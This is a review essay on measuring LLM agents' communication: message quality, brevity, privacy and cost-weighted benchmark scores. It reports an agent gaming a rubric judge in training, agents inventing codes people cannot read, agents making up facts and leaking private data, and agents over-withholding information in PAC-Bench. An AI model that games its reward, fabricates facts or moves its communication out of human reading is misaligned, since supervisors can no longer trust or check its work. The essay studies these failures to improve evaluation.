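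*Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence that rewriting agents' replies can make them easier to use, but it does not test whether this improves later work. The study looked at the replies that agents send to people after long tasks. It counted a reply as unusable if it relied on things the person had not seen, was in the wrong language or did not answer the request. Having a second model rewrite the replies cut the unusable share from 52% to 36%, and people who compared the versions without knowing which was which confirmed the improvement. Testing the effect on later work would take another experiment, in which people act on either the original or the rewritten reply.

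### Good messages in an overloaded set

In other studies, communication was related to outcomes. Pairs that agreed on how to refer to positions did better in the maze study, and irrelevant instructions made moves less likely to succeed when VanderHoeven and colleagues used *CRAFT*'s own simulator. *MECoBench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated physical environments, reports that removing communication consistently lowered performance, especially in larger teams and in tasks with a fixed order of steps. But sending more messages may not help. In *AgentWorld* (2026), which compared four models on long collaborative tasks, the model that communicated most ranked third.

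These findings are compatible with *CRAFT*'s because a message can be good by itself and still make the set of messages worse. Suppose two directors each correctly report a different misplaced block, while a third names the next block to place. All three messages are true, new and specific, but the builder can make only one move, and none of the directors says which to make first. If the directors raise new corrections every turn, the builder may spend the game on repairs.

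A high volume of messages can have the same effect as conflict. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Siboni, Springer and Rostami, 2026) describes several agents diagnosing a patient with chest pain. All of them can read a chart that suggests a heart attack, and three also have one test result each. Together, the results point to a tear in the aorta instead. Almost every message repeats the chart and the diagnosis it suggests, so the receiver sees the misleading evidence many times and each decisive result only once.

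Their experiment changed only what each agent received. In the first condition, agents read the latest messages of six randomly chosen peers. In the second, a program looked for sentences of evidence that agents had restated in their messages. It sent each sentence once per round to every agent that lacked it, without the senders' reasoning or answers. Averaged over group sizes from four to 32, the second condition raised accuracy by 39 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark, and used 10% to 46% fewer tokens.

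The program could pass on only what agents had already written, so the needed facts were also available in the ordinary condition. Some facts may not have reached an agent that heard only six peers, but letting agents hear everyone did not raise accuracy there. Shortening the text was not enough either, since a random selection of evidence and a language model's summary, both cut to the same length, did worse than the program's selection.

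The size of the gain is partly due to the tasks, in which the shared evidence always led to a wrong answer or no answer. The program also had a list of the evidence each agent held, which is rarely available in open-ended work. But the experiment changed what receivers read while keeping the agents and their evidence the same, so it is much stronger evidence about communication than *CRAFT*'s comparison of 15 models.

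An evaluator can test for the same problem on a small scale by adding messages to a set one at a time. For example, a builder might choose a correct move in 18 of 20 reruns with two directors' messages, but in only 9 of 20 after a third director's message is added. The third message has then made the set worse for that builder, even if a judge scores it highest of the three.

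## Deciding whether to report, require or reward communication quality

An evaluator can use a measure of message quality in three ways. Reporting it next to the success rate helps developers find out what went wrong. Making it part of a benchmark score means that agents have to communicate well to rank highly. Using it as a training reward changes how the agents communicate. The harm from a faulty measure grows from one use to the next, so each needs stronger checks:

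| Use | What a faulty measure does | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Report it | Sends a developer after the wrong fault, which a rerun can reveal | It detects faults the evaluator has planted, such as a deleted fact |
| Include it in a benchmark score | Ranks the wrong team first | Raising the score by rewriting messages improves results |
| Train on it | Teaches agents to produce whatever the measure wrongly rewards | The score still tracks results after agents have trained on it |

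### The case for measuring messages

The best-supported argument for these measures is that they help locate a failure. In *AgentWorld*, the best model completed 52% of the tasks, but a developer can't tell from that figure what to fix. Sorting the communication errors into six types is more useful, because it shows that 37.7% of them were stale or redundant messages. The experiments in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* went further by checking which facts arrived, which distinguished senders that left something out from receivers that mishandled a complete message.

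There is also evidence that measuring messages helps assign credit within a team. If all agents receive the same reward when the team succeeds, an agent that did nothing receives it too. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, warn that this can encourage free-riding. They credited each agent with the difference between the team's result and the result without that agent. Training on this credit often improved the performance of pairs of agents on mathematics problems, though the gains varied between models and datasets. Chen and colleagues used reruns to estimate the value of single messages and trained a two-agent team on those estimates. The team outperformed the strongest alternative they tried.

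Both results support rewarding a message for its effect on the outcome, but they are not evidence for rewarding qualities that a judge rates, such as clarity. Even credit for single messages has had little study. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training methods for agent teams, found fewer examples of it than of any other kind of credit.

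Measures of messages can almost by definition distinguish teams that succeed equally often, but the difference does not always matter. It mattered to the people in Peng and colleagues' sorting game, who succeeded about as often with a silent partner as with a talkative one but found the silent partner more confusing.

The cost argument also has experimental support. When Siboni and colleagues sent each piece of evidence to each agent only once, the agents used fewer tokens and answered more questions correctly. The potential savings are growing because token use is growing. Weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, according to He and colleagues. These figures cover all uses of the models, not only messages between agents.

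The argument about new partners is weaker, although success with one partner can be a poor guide to success with another. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) trained a speaker and a listener together on a picture-matching game. When training adjusted only how the speaker chose among captions, the trained listener succeeded 88% of the time and human listeners 92%. When training also adjusted how both agents processed the pictures, the trained listener's success rate rose to 96% and human listeners' fell to 88%, although the captions were still fluent English. In one case the speaker said "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures.

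Language models can also come to depend on a particular partner. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), one agent described the symptoms of a fictional alien to another agent, which looked up the treatment. After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced the first agent with a newcomer that had seen up to ten rounds of messages and actions. One Opus 4.7 team succeeded in 94% of the later rounds when it stayed together, but in only 55% with a newcomer. A GPT-5.4 team did better with a newcomer, succeeding in 97% of the later rounds compared with 85% when it stayed together. The researchers chose these teams to illustrate the contrast, so the figures are not typical.

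Neither study tested whether a quality score would have predicted how well newcomers did. One obvious candidate, how closely messages resemble English, did not seem to matter in the examples Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compared. So far, only argument supports the claim that quality scores predict how well agents work with new partners. An evaluator who needs to know this should test the agents with new partners.

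The last argument is that measuring messages can help keep them readable by people. There is good evidence that agents under pressure to be brief stop writing ordinary English. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues counted every character agents wrote against a budget. With 2,000 characters per round, the proprietary models kept to English and succeeded 92% of the time. With 150 characters and a chance to discuss conventions between rounds, they often invented codes. One GPT-5.4 team wrote "@L12gA" to mean a gentle 12-second tone at all six faces of the alien, starting from the left.

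These codes worked better than abbreviated English under the tight budget. The most successful Opus 4.7 team used a code and succeeded in 80% of rounds, while the least successful used shortened English and never succeeded. The evidence that people could not read the codes is the researchers' own judgement and the low probability an English language model assigned to the messages. But *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that models told to invent an efficient language produced ones that outsiders struggled to interpret. No one has yet tested whether scoring readability would keep agents' exchanges readable in real use.

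### Is success all that matters?

The simplest objection is that a team exists to complete a task, so a team that completes it has communicated well enough. *CRAFT* partly supports this objection. The models with higher message scores built less, so a developer who chose a model by its message score would have chosen badly.

For a cheap, repeated task with fixed agents and a result that a program can check, success and total cost may indeed be all an evaluator needs. But success can hide what the messages are doing, even from a developer who cares only about success. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, studied agents that send each other internal numerical states instead of text, known as latent communication. They compared the receiver's accuracy with no message, with the right message, and with a message about another problem:

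| Model and test | Total effect of the message (points) | Effect that remained with a message about another problem | Effect of the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |

On competition mathematics, more than half of the gain did not depend on what the sender had worked out about the problem, so a developer might be able to get that part without a sender. On school mathematics, the content of the messages helped, but receiving any message did slightly more harm, so the success rate makes the messages look nearly useless. The developer should therefore fix how the receiver takes in messages instead of removing the sender.

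### Do machines need to write like people?

Another objection is that quality scores reward a human style. Judges prefer certain kinds of writing, as earlier tests of padding and formatting showed, and agents may not need to write at all. *Beyond tokens* (2026) notes that when agents communicate in text, the sender has to generate a message token by token and the receiver has to process it again. It also estimates that choosing a token compresses the sender's internal state by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. That estimate is based on the state's capacity, and much of what is lost may be irrelevant to the task. Still, the survey of training methods reports that one method that replaces text with internal states improved results by 14.6% without training.

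This objection holds for scoring style, but not for measures based on what the receiver does. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) swapped internal states between cases, much as an evaluator would swap written messages. The right content had close to the maximum value when the receiver needed the sender's private information, and little or no detectable value when it didn't. The code "@L12gA" would also pass a sufficiency test with the partner that helped invent it, although a judge would probably call it unclear.

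A third party cannot read a code or an internal state. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes readability by bystanders as one of the services a shared language provides. The people responsible for the agents therefore require readability, and the evaluator should score it separately from whether the partner understands. A direct test is to show the messages to a person or an unrelated model and ask what the agents have agreed to do.

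### Does brevity remove reasons that people need?

A receiving agent often needs less information than the person who supervises it. "Restart server 3" may be enough for an agent that trusts the sender, but the supervisor also needs to know that the sender inferred the fault from one unreliable sensor. If a concision score counts only what the receiver needs, it penalises the sender for mentioning the sensor.

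Long messages are not necessarily easier to check, though. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research in which verbose reasoning made weaker models worse at oversight and put more strain on human readers. The paper tests legibility by giving a weaker model part of a stronger model's reasoning and checking whether the weaker model can continue it successfully.

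The solution is to treat the supervisor as another receiver. The evaluator plants errors in some of the sender's conclusions and measures how many a supervisor catches from the messages alone. If removing the sentence about the sensor lowers that number, the sentence is not waste. The agents could also keep the reasons in a separate record for the supervisor, so the receiving agent does not have to read them. The evaluator would then report the lengths of the message and the record separately.

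### Agents can learn to satisfy the measure

When a score becomes a training reward, agents will learn whatever raises it, even if it makes their messages worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. A judge model checked each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria, for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge considered met.

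With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward rose sharply, but much of the rise came from credit the judge gave wrongly. Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share that three stronger judges unanimously rejected grew from 39% to 65%. The most common error, in about a third of cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of false credits was between 15% and 21% and did not grow.

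Even with the better judge, the answers got worse. The three stronger judges rated the medical answers on scales from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

These judges preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on 86% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78% when they didn't. A likely reason is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. The model could therefore score higher by adding facts, disclaimers and headings. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights.

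*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same pattern in medical consultations. Coverage of the criteria rose by five points, while the appropriateness of the answers fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. This happened in every training run and at both model sizes.

Neither study trained agents on messages to each other, but the same risk applies to such training. The criterion "Does it state a constraint that is not in the receiver's notes?" also rewards including something, so a sender trained on it could learn to list every constraint it can find, relevant or not. The evaluator can add criteria that penalise unsupported and unneeded facts, but it is hard to list every way a message can be bad.

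One way to detect the problem is to compare the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge as training goes on. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps on test questions unlike those used in training. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the agent is learning to exploit the training judge. A judge that is always too generous can't explain this pattern, because its generosity would raise all its scores by the same amount.

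Both judges apply the same criteria, so this check can miss what those criteria leave out. The judges would agree about an answer that meets an incomplete list, as Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judges did when they had the rubric. The evaluator should therefore also measure something outside the criteria. For agents, the best measure is the success of a receiver that reads the messages but took no part in the training.

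### When privacy requires saying less

Agents that work for different owners may know things that would help their partner but that they must not reveal. *PAC-Bench* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks of this kind, each for two agents with private information, a shared goal and explicit privacy rules. In one example, a logistics company's agent has to schedule a meeting without revealing another client's appointments. The agent only needs to say "Thursday doesn't work, so let's meet on Friday." Adding that the company is meeting Company C on Thursday would break the rule, but a judge that rewards explanations might well give a higher score to the message that includes it.

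PAC-Bench scores the task and privacy separately, then counts how often a pair satisfies both in full. Two GPT-5.1 agents completed 76% of the tasks and kept all the privacy rules in 73%, but did both in only 56%. The results depended more on which model started the conversation than on its partner. Averaged over four partners, pairs satisfied both in 54% of tasks when GPT-5.1 started, 30% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet did, 20% with Llama 3.3 and 19% with Qwen 3.

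Park and colleagues describe three common failures:

- Early leaks: about 75% of the worst privacy scores came within an agent's first three messages.
- Too much caution: in about 35% of sampled cases, agents hid more than the rules required. One agent had to mask the port number in a database address and masked most of the address as well, which left its partner unable to use it.
- Invented details: 41% of sampled task failures came from agents that made up facts instead of saying that they could not share the real ones.

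The evidence is mixed on the researchers' conclusion that privacy rules substantially harm collaboration. The share of requirements met was 3 to 8 points lower with the rules than without them. Full completion fell by about 10 points when GPT-5.1 or Claude started, but rose by 1.5 points when Llama started and 7 when Qwen did. Some of the published rates are also inconsistent. With Qwen starting and GPT-5.1 as its partner, 64% of runs completed the task and 71% kept the rules, so at least 35% must have done both, but the published figure is 30%.

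When some facts are private, an evaluator should still measure informativeness, but the list of needed facts should contain only those the sender may share. Likewise, the full-information baseline should be an agent that has the receiver's own facts and everything the sender may reveal. Otherwise the evaluator blames the sender for a loss that no permitted message could have avoided. "I can't share that figure" should count as a good message, since the sender might otherwise invent one.

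### Training for goals and brevity together

Vaduguru and colleagues' speakers showed the risk of rewarding only success or only brevity. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, a September 2026 study, trained for both in negotiations and other social situations. Their method, TACT, works as follows:

1. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, writes a message to a partner.
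2. A larger model proposes two alternatives. One says the same thing in fewer words, and the other may change what the agent does, for example by accepting a condition.
3. The partner replies once to the original and once to each alternative.
4. The small model estimates how much each exchange supports its goal. The estimate, I, is the rise in the average log probability that it gives to the text of the goal after reading the exchange.
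5. A program selects the alternative with the highest I/C, where C is its length in tokens. Both alternatives need a positive I. The reworded message must also be shorter than the original, and the changed action must have a higher I than the original.
6. The larger model reads the selected alternative and rates each token of the original message. Training makes the small model more likely to write the tokens that the larger model favours.

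The researchers compared TACT with the untrained model, with the same model told to be concise "without compromising goal achievement", and with plain training, in which the larger model rated tokens without any alternatives. The main test was SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations in which a judge model scores goal achievement from 0 to 10. They then ran a similar test, AgentSense, without further training.

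| Method | SOTOPIA goal score | SOTOPIA tokens | SOTOPIA turns | AgentSense goals reached | AgentSense tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.33 | 300 | 13.1 | 48.4% | 900 |
| Told to be concise | 4.69 | 235 | 13.0 | 45.2% | 622 |
| Plain training | 4.96 | 275 | 11.1 | 54.6% | 842 |
| TACT | 5.61 | 281 | 14.2 | 54.2% | 790 |

On SOTOPIA, TACT scored 0.92 points higher than the concise prompt (interval 0.62 to 1.23) but used 46 more tokens. On the 14 hardest scenarios, its lead was 0.51 points, and the interval included zero. The prompt saved far more tokens. It cut token use by 22% on SOTOPIA, where the goal score rose, and by 31% on AgentSense, where the share of goals reached fell by about three points. TACT cut token use by 7% on SOTOPIA and 12% on AgentSense compared with the untrained model.

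TACT therefore mainly helps an agent reach more goals without writing more. On AgentSense, even that gain may come from training in general, because plain training reached about as many goals with 7% more tokens. The token counts cover only the trained agent, and its partner may have written more on SOTOPIA, where TACT's conversations had more turns than the untrained model's.

It is also unclear how much the I/C rule contributed. Choosing at random among the eligible alternatives gave a SOTOPIA goal score of 5.05, close to the 5.09 from choosing by I alone and the 5.01 from choosing by length alone. TACT scored higher, at 5.61, but the researchers chose its checkpoint from several saved during training and tested only the final checkpoint of the other three. Language models assigned the goal scores, and three of them ranked TACT first, but no people rated the conversations.

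The rule has the same weakness as bits per token. Suppose the original message has an I of 0.30 and uses 40 tokens, the reworded message has an I of 0.12 and uses 10, and the changed action has an I of 0.40 and uses 50. The two alternatives have I-to-token ratios of 0.012 and 0.008, so the program selects the reworded message, although it supports the goal less than half as well as the original. Requiring the reworded message to keep most of the original's I would prevent this.

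When the partner is a person, training may need to reward more than goals and brevity. In *CollabBench*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play cooperative games with simulated players of varied personalities. They rewarded the agents for efficiency and for how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic their messages were. When either the message reward or the variety of personalities was removed, agents neglected communication and acted as if they were playing alone. With both, a small Qwen model improved by 19.5% on efficiency and 24.4% on the ratings of its messages.

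### How the weight on cost decides the ranking

A benchmark that combines success and cost into one score has to decide how much each is worth. Suppose team A succeeds in 90% of runs and uses 2,000 tokens per run, while team B succeeds in 86% and uses 600. A simple combined score is

score = success rate in % − w × (tokens / 1,000)

where w is the number of percentage points that 1,000 tokens are worth.

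| w | Team A | Team B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0 | 85.4 | A |
| 2 | 86.0 | 84.8 | A |
| 3 | 84.0 | 84.2 | B |
| 5 | 80.0 | 83.0 | B |

The teams tie when w is 4/1.4, or about 2.9. Only the evaluator's choice of weight changes between the second row and the third.

As with single messages, the weight makes more sense as the cost of a failure. Over 100 runs, team A uses 140,000 more tokens and avoids four failures, so each avoided failure takes 35,000 extra tokens, or 35 cents at $10 per million tokens. Team A is the better choice if a failure costs more than that. But if a failure is harmless and easy to detect, team B can try again. With one retry, and if its attempts are independent, it succeeds 98% of the time and uses 684 tokens on average. Reporting success rate and token use separately lets users in either situation choose between the teams, which a single score doesn't.

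In some benchmarks, the weight is hard to see because each team's token count is scaled against the highest of any team. Suppose the score is 90% success rate plus 10% efficiency, where efficiency is 1 minus the team's token count divided by that highest count. With only A and B, A scores 0.810 and B scores 0.844. If a third team that uses 10,000 tokens joins, A rises to 0.890 and B to 0.868, so A now ranks above B even though neither team's results have changed.

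A single score also hides how uncertain its parts are. With 100 runs per team, the four-point difference in success has a margin of error of about nine points either way, while the difference in tokens may be nearly certain.

Averages over several qualities have the same problem. On SOTOPIA, TACT had the highest goal score, but another trained model had the highest average over all seven qualities the judge rated, mainly because it did more for the relationship between the characters. That model used 436 tokens, compared with 281 for TACT. A single rating of communication can also be too coarse. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) notes that two teams can get the same rating even if one mostly disagrees and the other mostly makes suggestions.

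*DecArena* (2026), a test of large networks of agents, reports task success, collaboration quality and efficiency as three figures. It also reports collaboration separately for tasks that require help from another agent, because tasks that one agent can do alone would inflate the average. Each figure needs a clear label. The token count in *MASBench*, for example, covers only messages between agents, not all the tokens used in the run. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) warns that a low message count can mean either efficiency or too little communication, so it also reports how often agents gave truthful help when asked.

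Some requirements should not be part of a weighted score. If privacy is worth 20% of a score, a team can make up for leaking a customer's data by finishing more tasks. A benchmark that requires privacy or readability should set a minimum for each and count the runs that meet every minimum and complete the task, as PAC-Bench does. It can report those runs' token use alongside the count.
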